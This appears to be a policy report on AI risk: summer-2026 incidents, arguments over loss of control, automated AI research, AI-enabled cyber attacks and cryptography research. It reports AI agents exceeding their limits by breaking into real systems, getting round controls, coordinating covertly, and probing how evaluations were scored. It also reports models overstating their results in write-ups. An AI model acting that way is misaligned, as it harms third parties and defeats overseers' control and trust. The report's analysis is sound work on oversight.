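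METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, more than stealing the answers. "Motive" here means the purpose that best explains their actions, and does not imply feelings or consciousness. The behaviour resembles that of an exam candidate who breaks into the examiner's office to read the marking scheme. It is alarming, but very different from a plan to gain power or escape.

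Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developer intends. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

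AISI also had an incident, during an evaluation in which its staff had deliberately enabled internet access. It stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published the results. AISI exists to study this danger, so its lapse is a poor sign for organisations with less expertise.

*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September, gives the fullest official account of the British government's view. Across the incidents it describes, agents got round technical controls, reached real systems they were not supposed to, set up unintended channels to coordinate with one another and, in some cases, tried to get people outside the test to take actions the agents' operators had not intended. The statement does not list resistance to shutdown among these behaviours.

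Narayan also gave mitigating circumstances. All the incidents arose in testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced, and some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Narayan said that existing best practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". The failure was by those running the agents. The companies whose systems the agents broke into had no part in the tests, and each had met the cyber security standards of its own jurisdiction.

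Politicians reacted quickly. Members of the US Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). In Britain, the chair of the Commons science committee asked ministers in a letter published by UK Parliament whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee complained in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards, and that this had damaged public trust.

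California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards and that the company had endangered the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". These are only allegations, and the state can argue that OpenAI was careless without showing that a catastrophe nearly happened. But if a court finds that the break-in was foreseeable, developers will find it harder to claim that they could not have expected the next one.

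Whether the Hugging Face break-in was a "loss of control" depends on the definition:

| Definition | What must be true | Does the break-in count? |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | Probably not; nothing published suggests that OpenAI could not stop its agents |
| IST, as quoted in *Signals in the Noise* | The operator can no longer prevent unintended outcomes or restore a safe state | Arguably, while the attack lasted |
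| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* | Developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system | Yes, on its broad definition; METR's account of the motive does not point to power-seeking |
| California's SB 53 | The model evades the control of its developer or user | Probably, as conduct; the harm was far below the catastrophic threshold |

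The incidents show that agents pursuing a task now take actions that nobody intended and that would be serious crimes if a person took them. They also show that hundreds of agents can work together in this way. They don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the testers chose tasks that rewarded hacking and sometimes removed the usual safeguards. They also don't show whether an agent would resist efforts to regain control of it, which matters most for catastrophic risk.

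### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting an active loss of control, on a catastrophic scale, can be set out as four premises:

1. AI systems will be capable enough to act effectively against human wishes.
2. Some of them will be disposed to do so.
3. Those systems will have the opportunity.
4. People will not be able to regain control in time.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If someone gives each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 6%. At 90% each it is about 66%, and at 20% each it is less than 0.2%. People who differ moderately about each premise can therefore differ greatly about the conclusion, which may partly explain why expert opinion is so spread out. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has a sound way to measure how likely any of the premises is.

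The best-known sceptics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world as electricity and the internet did, over decades and with people in charge throughout. They published the essay more than a year before the Hugging Face incident, so there is now evidence bearing on some of their arguments that they didn't have when they wrote it.

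### Will systems be capable enough?

To stay out of human control, a system would need several skills, including copying itself to new machines and continuing to run there. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that some of the capabilities needed to evade control are improving. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that models' hacking skills have also grown quickly, and that by February 2026 the length of cyber task they could complete alone was doubling in under five months.

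Narayanan and Kapoor reply that capability is different from power. A system can do very well on tests and still have little ability to change the world, because that depends on money, equipment, legal authority and people's cooperation. Humans also use tools, including AI, so the right comparison is between an AI system acting alone and people using AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the AI acting alone would be far ahead.

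This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence automatically brings domination, but it is weaker against the narrower claim the premise depends on. An agent that can get into enough computers does not have to outwit humanity at everything, and in 2026 agents got into several that met the applicable security standards. A developer can also run one model as hundreds of agents, which can share what they learn.

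To stay beyond anyone's control for months after breaking in, a system would also have to keep finding computing power and probably money while governments and companies hunted for it. The 2026 incidents weaken Bengio and colleagues' judgment that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, but they are mainly evidence about hacking and provide much less evidence about long-term survival.

### Will any of them be disposed to act against people?

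Developers train a model by rewarding some results and penalising others, rather than by writing out its goals, so the tendencies that emerge may differ from the ones they wanted. The worry is that the same steps are useful for many different goals. A system will usually do better with more resources and information, and it cannot achieve its goal if someone turns it off. On this argument, a system could come into conflict with people without hating them or having any awareness.

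Narayanan and Kapoor consider this highly speculative. They argue that a system would have to perform well on less important tasks before anyone put it in charge of something important. A system that took instructions absurdly literally or lacked common sense would fail at those tasks, and its owners would not give it more important ones. Companies also have a commercial reason to weed out such behaviour, since customers don't want an assistant that breaks the law to complete a task.

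The summer's incidents count against this reply, because the good record of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on routine work was a poor guide to how they behaved in unusual conditions. The models had not failed their earlier trials and were among the most useful products in the world, but they still behaved recklessly when a difficult task was combined with a scoring system and an open route to the internet.

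The investigators' findings on motive somewhat favour the sceptics. METR found agents that tried to find out how the test was scored, and Anthropic found models that pursued their assigned tasks too hard. Neither finding shows a system with a goal of its own that outlasts the task. The evidence for overreach is now strong, but the evidence that a system would seek lasting power is much weaker. The premise requires at least overreach that continues when people try to stop it.

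Researchers want to measure this tendency separately from ability. The Singapore Consensus distinguishes a system's capability to undermine control from its "propensity" to do so, meaning how often and why it uses the capability. It also lists things to track before a disaster, such as autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown. A low measured propensity would be reassuring, though less so for systems that run in large numbers. If an agent behaved dangerously in one task out of a million and a company ran ten million tasks a day, there would be about ten cases a day.

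### Will they have the opportunity?

Companies already give agents access to the internet, code and passwords, because agents are not much use without it. Competition pushes companies to give more, since a firm whose agents must ask permission for every step will be slower than a rival that doesn't require this.

Sceptics have a strong case here, because people decide what access to grant. Narayanan and Kapoor point to familiar engineering methods, such as limiting a system to the permissions it needs, monitoring it and adding automatic cut-offs. None of these requires solving the problem of giving AI the right goals. They also expect businesses to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. Narayan's conclusion that best practice would almost certainly have prevented the 2026 incidents supports them. So does the response of AISI, which is tightening limits on internet access, monitoring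 its evaluations as they run and strengthening the sealed environments in which it tests agents.

Best practice existed, but three of the organisations best placed to follow it did not. Most industrial accidents could likewise have been prevented by following known practice. This premise is true if even one operator among thousands makes a serious mistake with a sufficiently capable system, and cheap, widespread AI means more operators. The sceptics' measures would certainly reduce the risk, but how much depends on whether governments and customers insist on them.

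### Could people regain control in time?

People have investigated every incident disclosed so far. AI systems run on physical machines that use a lot of electricity, in buildings that people own. Narayanan and Kapoor put much of their trust in resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a failure and recover. Similarly, according to the 2023 British analysis, AI systems could become an existential threat only if they outpaced people's efforts to contain them.

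Physical control works well on a system in one known data centre, less well on one that has copied itself to computers in many countries, and badly on one that the economy cannot do without. If agents ran a country's payments, switching them all off might be technically simple but disastrous for the country. The words "extremely costly" belong in the definition because of cases like this.

The other difficulty is having enough time to respond. Last summer, hundreds of agents trying to pass a test coordinated over several days through a channel that their operators had not intended. People would have less time to respond to a system that had a reason to stay hidden. In 2026 ministers committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a government capability for responding to incidents involving agents. Even people who doubt the other premises have reason to support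 spending on response, because it also helps with ordinary malfunctions and attacks by humans.

This fourth premise is the hardest to test in advance, because a drill cannot reproduce an opponent that nobody has built yet. It is also the premise most affected by how fast AI improves.

### When AI builds AI

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 distinguishes "AI R&D automation" from "recursive self-improvement". AI R&D automation is the growing use of AI in AI research, for tasks such as writing code, repairing research infrastructure and running experiments. This is already happening, though people still set the priorities and judge the results. Recursive self-improvement is the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention needed. Better AI would do better research, which would produce better AI, and so on.

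The boundary between routine AI development and recursive self-improvement is blurred because AI research has always used computers to build better computers. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, discusses how to tell the two apart and which set-ups call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic are already working to build self-improving AI while warning about it, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*.

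The feedback loop leads to runaway progress only if AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of that research. Suppose a new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation does research well enough to cut the time for the next by a fifth. The next takes 9.6 months, the one after that 7.7, and the total for any number of generations never exceeds 60 months. On paper, progress becomes infinitely fast within five years. Now suppose that each generation also needs 25% more research than the last, because the easy ideas have been used up. The two effects cancel, and every generation takes 12 months. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow the loop further. AISI therefore says that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

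Faster progress from the loop would leave less time to measure what a new model can do and to develop safeguards for it, which makes the fourth premise more likely to hold. As AI does more of the work, each generation of models also shapes the next to a greater degree. A flaw in one model's goals could then pass to its successor without anyone having examined the step where this happened, which bears on the second premise.

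### AISI's letter to the prime minister

AISI's director and its director of research wrote to Burnham about these risks on 29 November 2026, and AISI published the letter the next day at his request (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is accelerating development. They thought that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

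They "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially significant consequences for harm, according to the extracts printed by Self (2026) in *Burnham*. This central judgment is heavily qualified and gives no probability or date, so it would be wrong to quote the letter as a forecast that humans will lose control.

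Two other passages are firmer. The directors had found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be good enough for much more powerful models. Sceptics could accept this while still expecting the techniques to improve. The directors also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way. That is plausible, because the companies hold most of the relevant data, but the argument is difficult to use responsibly, since it can justify alarm whether or not the evidence appears. The best answer is to require better evidence from the companies, and the institute's primer discusses what evidence would help governments and the public keep track.

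Burnham read out the central judgment to MPs with its uncertainty included, but his own language was stronger. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". He also called for an international agreement built on four principles, the first of which is human control. A prime minister may reasonably act on a risk that advisers consider highly uncertain, but the tipping point is his conclusion from their evidence, and the evidence is worth assessing separately.

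### How much AI research does AI do?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Other companies report similar changes. According to *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026), OpenAI said that agent workdays per researcher had risen elevenfold over five months.

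These numbers measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster they progress. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole project would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Under the same assumptions, AI would have to do 90% of the project for a tenfold speed-up. The real effect could be higher if AI also helped with the work that humans lead, or lower if Claude's share were mostly easy tasks.

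METR's independent assessment of Anthropic provides better evidence of actual acceleration. According to Ginns and colleagues, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at about twice their historical rate since October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Benchmarks are imperfect measures of ability, and one company over one year is a small sample. But the finding deserves more weight than a company's estimate of its own automation, because it comes from an outside assessor looking at results.

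Epoch AI, a research group, ran a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that human researchers had developed and the models had not seen, and allowed them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

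The two kinds of evidence are compatible. AI may be speeding up research a good deal by doing the coding and running the experiments, while people still supply most of the new ideas. Full recursive self-improvement would require AI to supply those ideas too. Epoch AI's result is substantial evidence against the view that this has already been achieved, but it covers only one problem, and the models involved were no longer the newest when the results came out. Fist, Khan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but its effect on capabilities is less clear.

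### Why the forecasters disagree

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines for advanced AI. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

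The researcher Ege Erdil expects this to take longer. In a debate later that month, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts differ more in tone than in content, because they concern different events. Replacing AI researchers is a much narrower achievement than automating all work, so someone could consistently expect the first in 2027 and the second in 2040. The forecasters do disagree about how soon AI will have superhuman ability in almost everything. The AI Futures Project expects this to follow quickly from automated research, while Erdil considers it possible but unlikely this decade.

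In interviews reported by the newsletter The Attack Surface, 12 of the 21 people who clearly addressed the question expected current trends in scaling to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers. Interviewees generally accepted that AI can improve AI development, but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound into a runaway process, and how soon. Experts at a July 2025 workshop, described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, had also disagreed about how far automation could go, and the organisers attributed this to the experts' assumptions about how research works.

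More data will settle some of this. If Anthropic's 26% rises to 80% and its models improve no faster, the people who expect bottlenecks will have been right. If progress instead accelerates with automation, governments may have only months to respond. Even a 20% chance before 2029 is high by the standards of emergency planning. It would fall in the second-highest likelihood band of Britain's risk register, alongside risks that departments already have plans for.

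## AI-enabled cyber attacks

The AI agents that escaped their operators' control in the summer of 2026 did so by hacking, so loss of control and cyber attack already overlap. But most hackers are people who want money or secrets, and so far AI has mainly made them faster. The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations defend their computers, is Britain's chief assessor of the danger. According to its report *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work.

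### Three risks under one name

When officials talk about AI and cyber attacks, they may mean attacks by people using AI, attacks by an AI agent that nobody told to attack, or attacks by people on AI systems.

In an AI-assisted attack, a person picks the target and the model does some or nearly all of the work. The NCSC has found criminals using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI agent carry out a hack by itself. Security specialists designed these tools to test their own side's defences. Artex, the framework attracting most attention, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

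In July, AI agents that nobody had told to attack broke into Hugging Face. Such agents don't need exceptional hacking skills. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the models in most of the summer's incidents got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. In one case, however, an agent broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Narayan.

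Attackers can target AI systems without using AI themselves, for example by stealing a model's parameters or hiding instructions in a web page that a company's agent will read and follow. In May 2025, the NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* warned that building AI into critical infrastructure would almost certainly give attackers more ways in, and that developers would almost certainly put speed ahead of security.

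Criminal misuse, agents that overreach, and attacks on AI systems need different remedies. A developer can train a model to refuse requests from suspected criminals, but that doesn't stop an agent from going too far on an innocent task. Whoever runs the agent is responsible for containing it. Protecting an AI system from outsiders is mostly security work for the companies that built it and those that bought it.

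An agent that works alone for fifteen hours on a target a criminal chose is still helping the criminal. Officials often obscure this by using "autonomous" both for agents that need no help and for agents that nobody directed.

### From a software flaw to a catastrophe

All large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let attackers in. Finding them used to take skilled people a long time, which gave much insecure software some protection. In remarks reported by Martin (2026) in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne argued that the danger is growing because AI lets attackers find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a much larger scale. Big suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched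 more than a thousand in October 2026.

Each time a software flaw is discovered, attackers race to exploit it before users install the fix. Publishing the fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. By May 2025 the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack had shrunk to days, and the NCSC expected AI to shorten it further.

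Attackers who work faster can reach more organisations before they install a fix. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 organisations use a program with a security flaw, and every ten days half of those still exposed install the fix. If attackers take 30 days to build a working attack, they can reach 1,250 organisations. If AI cuts that to one day, they can reach about 9,300.

The damage spreads when many organisations depend on one program or supplier. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 was an accident that spread this way. In 2026 hackers targeted software used by supermarkets across Europe, and several British meat suppliers found their fridges had heated up overnight, according to *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's computers and demands payment, hit the health service through one supplier,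 Synnovis, and the NCSC judged that the attack had a significant impact on citizens.

A cyber attack would become a catastrophe only if essential services stayed down for longer than their backups lasted. Hospitals have generators and can go back to paper records, and shops hold some stock. A power cut of a few hours is a nuisance in most places, but one of several weeks would kill people. An attack can fail or be contained at any stage after a flaw is found, and so far none has caused mass deaths.

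### How AISI measures hacking ability

AISI expresses a model's hacking ability as a length of time. Its testers set the model self-contained tasks, such as taking a program apart to find a weakness and then exploiting it. They estimate how long each task would take a human expert. For over a third of the tasks they timed real experts, and for the rest they relied on experts' estimates. From the model's success rate they then calculate the length of task that it would complete 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the answer was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

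In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a year, the length would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one. If the best model could manage 16 minutes today, its successors a year later would manage about 45 minutes at the slower rate and over an hour and a half at the faster one.

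Two models that AISI tested in spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend implied. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its test had too few difficult tasks. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, all of which Mythos Preview completed on every attempt.

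AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the calculation no longer works. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but it also makes them understate what a well-funded attacker could do. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. However, the results may overstate what a model could do to a real company, because nobody defends the targets in these tasks.

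The pace of improvement is better established than any single estimate of task length. If AISI leaves out any one of the earlier models, its estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's results on general software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested ten professional security experts, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. But all three estimates rely on much the same method, so they may share its flaws.

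### The Zero Energy test

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model has to complete many steps in sequence. One of the first, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a small network with hardly any defences. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports the results of a much harder test. The test range imitates the network of a fictional research company, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

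The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier cyber ranges.

AISI listed many caveats. It had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff watching it, and one of the stronger Windows defences was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended. The range also left out cloud services, which most real companies rely on.

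The lack of human defenders is probably the most important of these. The NCSC finds that today's attack frameworks are easy to detect, so a bank's security team would have a good chance of noticing fifteen hours of probing. A small supplier with nobody monitoring its network might not notice, and attackers often reach larger targets through small suppliers.

The fact that the safeguards were disabled is less reassuring. Criminals can't buy GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, but they can remove them from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. In July 2026 AISI found that the open-weight model best at hacking, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. If the gap stays at four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the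 middle of 2027.

The NCSC responded on the day of the results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), though few organisations currently patch that fast.

### What the NCSC has forecast

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. It thought the more sophisticated uses were highly likely to remain limited to groups with resources such as good training data. By November 2026 it was warning that anyone could combine cheap, capable open models with a ready-made hacking framework. The 2024 view that sophisticated uses would remain limited to well-resourced groups was reasonable for the period it covered, but it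 is now out of date.

In its latest forecast, which runs to 2028, the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure. British intelligence analysts have traditionally used that term for a chance of about 80–90%. The NCSC also expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028.

The ransomware forecast could come true without a catastrophe. For example, a gang could use AI-written malware to lock a water company's billing system without interrupting the water supply. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the defence think tank RUSI's account of a lecture by Horne, reports a more worrying forecast. The NCSC thinks attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. That would cover most of the chain described above,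 except for how long essential services stayed down.

### The attack on the work and pensions department

On the night of Thursday 26 November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions detected an attack and took down a range of online services as a precaution. The department pays pensions and benefits to millions of people. Payments continued, and the department found no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal details, Pylas reported. The services were still down the following Tuesday.

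Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer he said "we are confirming that it ...", according to *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026). He did not say whether AI had assisted human hackers or an AI agent had carried out the attack. In its written statement, the Prime Minister's Office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools.

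Speed alone is weak evidence that an attack used AI, because hackers have used fast automated scripts for decades. Investigators may have better evidence that they can't publish. Canada made a similar claim about its own networks on the same day, and neither government had shown how it knew, according to KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026).

Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The government also plans to toughen the rules for essential services through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It has promised only to review whether those rules should cover government services such as the ones that went down.

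### More attacks or more reports?

In the same session, Burnham said that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). November's total was therefore more than six times the monthly average for that period. Burnham gave no numbers, so the total could be a handful of reports or hundreds.

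Part of the rise is probably real. On 24 November, before the attack on the department, the NCSC described a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, with reports from several sectors. The attackers' tools had also become cheap and easy to get.

But reporting probably changed as well. Victims see what an intruder did but usually have to guess which tools they used. In November the NCSC named six frameworks and explained how their behaviour differs from a human hacker's, and the FBI had issued an alert about Artex. Security teams that read these warnings would have recognised attacks that they might earlier have recorded as ordinary.

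Some attackers may also have switched to AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway. The number of AI-assisted attacks would then rise even if the total did not. This could explain why, at the start of November, officials had seen record numbers of software fixes but no matching rise in exploitation.

Burnham's comparison is good evidence that AI-assisted attacks are becoming more common, but it can't show that attacks overall have increased sixfold. To show that, the NCSC would have to publish counts of all serious incidents, with a fixed definition of AI assistance. Comparisons may soon get harder because the Bill will require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which will increase the number of reports even if attackers' behaviour doesn't change.

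### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. The NCSC predicts in its annual review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they control the environment and can monitor and change it. Defenders can also give an AI system the plans of their network, which an attacker would have to work out.

Two British government pilots helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities across government systems, according to the Cabinet Office. One project, DROMOS, began as a four-week trial and expanded to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. Ministers have since allocated £70 million to a centre that will look for weaknesses across the economy and £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents.

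These results are encouraging, but the press release's headline summary leaves out the important word "potential". Finding a thousand minor faults would also be less valuable than finding a handful of serious ones, and the announcement doesn't show how many flaws remain.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has argued that AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. He started from the maxim that all offensive problems are technical problems, and AI is good at those. Defenders also need a budget, permission to interrupt a service, and confidence that the repair won't break anything. An attacker's agent can fail a thousand times and try again, but a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network causes the same kind of harm as an attack. Chismon does not think autonomous defences are mature enough to rely on yet.

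The main difficulty for defenders is fixing flaws quickly enough. Even state-sponsored hackers often get in through flaws that have a patch nobody has installed. To save money, organisations also keep using old systems that suppliers no longer fix. AI can find the weakness in such a system in minutes, but the owner may still take years to replace it. The government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products, which would at least give suppliers a reason to find flaws before selling their products.

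Chismon and the annual review can both be right, since he was writing about the next few years and the review describes an advantage that defenders will have to work for. In the meantime, AI is likely to widen the gap between well-run and badly run organisations, as the NCSC predicted in 2025. A well-run organisation is still at risk if it depends on a badly run supplier.

### Why has no AI-enabled attack killed large numbers of people?

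Few attackers want mass deaths. Criminals want money, and several governments would hunt a gang that killed hundreds of people. Computer Weekly reported Horne as saying that hostile states were behind three-quarters of the attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure over the past year. A state usually has more to gain from spying, or from keeping its access for a future war, than from an attack that might start one. AI doesn't remove these reasons for restraint, but it could give small groups that don't share them the means to kill many people.

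Causing deaths is also harder than getting into a network. An intruder who wants to poison a water supply or keep the power off has to understand the physical equipment and defeat its safety systems, while engineers on site try to stop the attack by hand. The Zero Energy test contained no pumps or turbines, and it ended once the model had recovered an administrator's password hash, the scrambled form in which a computer stores a password.

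Deaths from cyber attacks can also be hard to identify. If a hospital loses its test results for a week and some patients die, doctors may never know which of them would otherwise have lived. Such deaths could add up without any single event that people would call a catastrophe.

The absence of such an attack so far is weak evidence about the future. If one happened every ten years on average, about nine years in ten would still pass without one. Models that can break into a hardened network on their own have also existed for only a few months. Officials scored the cyber attack scenarios in Britain's risk register before the Zero Energy results, which are a reason to review those scores.

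### The dispute over cryptography research

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secret and lets a computer check that a software update is genuine. Almost everyone relies on the same few methods. A serious weakness in one of them would expose even well-run organisations, and replacing a method throughout the world's software takes years.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that they had found cryptographic weaknesses. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency (NSA) then asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

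The companies replied on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by Shafi Goldwasser, a founder of modern cryptography, argues against slowing the research. Goldwasser wants researchers to disclose their discoveries carefully, but thinks nobody can assume that those discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, a pause at two American companies would mostly delay the people trying to repair them.

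The case for a pause is that a discovery can't be taken back. If a model finds weaknesses faster than engineers can replace the affected methods, everyone is worse off for a while, even if all the researchers mean well. Keeping the weaknesses secret could protect the public during that time. But the NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has an interest in leaving some weaknesses unrepaired. Outsiders therefore have reason to be wary of an arrangement that gives it early knowledge of them all.

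Goldwasser's argument is stronger against an open-ended pause than against a short delay. If open-weight models are as close behind in cryptography as they are in hacking, the companies lead by only a few months. That time would be useful mainly if engineers spent it replacing the weak methods. The replacement time depends on which methods are affected, and the companies are not disclosing that.

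## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

The main question about CBRN weapons is whether AI would let more people make them. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report, AI systems can write laboratory instructions, troubleshoot experiments and answer technical questions, but practical barriers to making the weapons remain.

### Four weapons under one label

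Chemical weapons poison people. Biological weapons use organisms, or the toxins they produce, to spread disease or death. Radiological devices scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, while nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atoms. Governments grouped the four long before modern AI. All can kill indiscriminately and are subject to special treaties or controls, and emergency services need similar training and protective equipment for all four.

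Grouping these weapons together is convenient for lawmakers but hides differences that matter for AI. Building a nuclear weapon requires material that states guard closely and a chatbot can't supply. The amount of material an attacker has limits the harm from a chemical or radiological attack, but a contagious pathogen reproduces, so a small release could in principle become a pandemic. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, it asked its biology experts to consider events much worse than COVID-19. For chemical weapons, the experts considered attacks with more than 3,000 casualties, worse than any known terrorist attack.

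Officials worry most about biological weapons because their worst case is the most severe, not because AI has been shown to help most in making them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested one model in all four fields and found a material effect only for radiological weapons. The effect was smallest for biological weapons.

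### Uplift compared with what?

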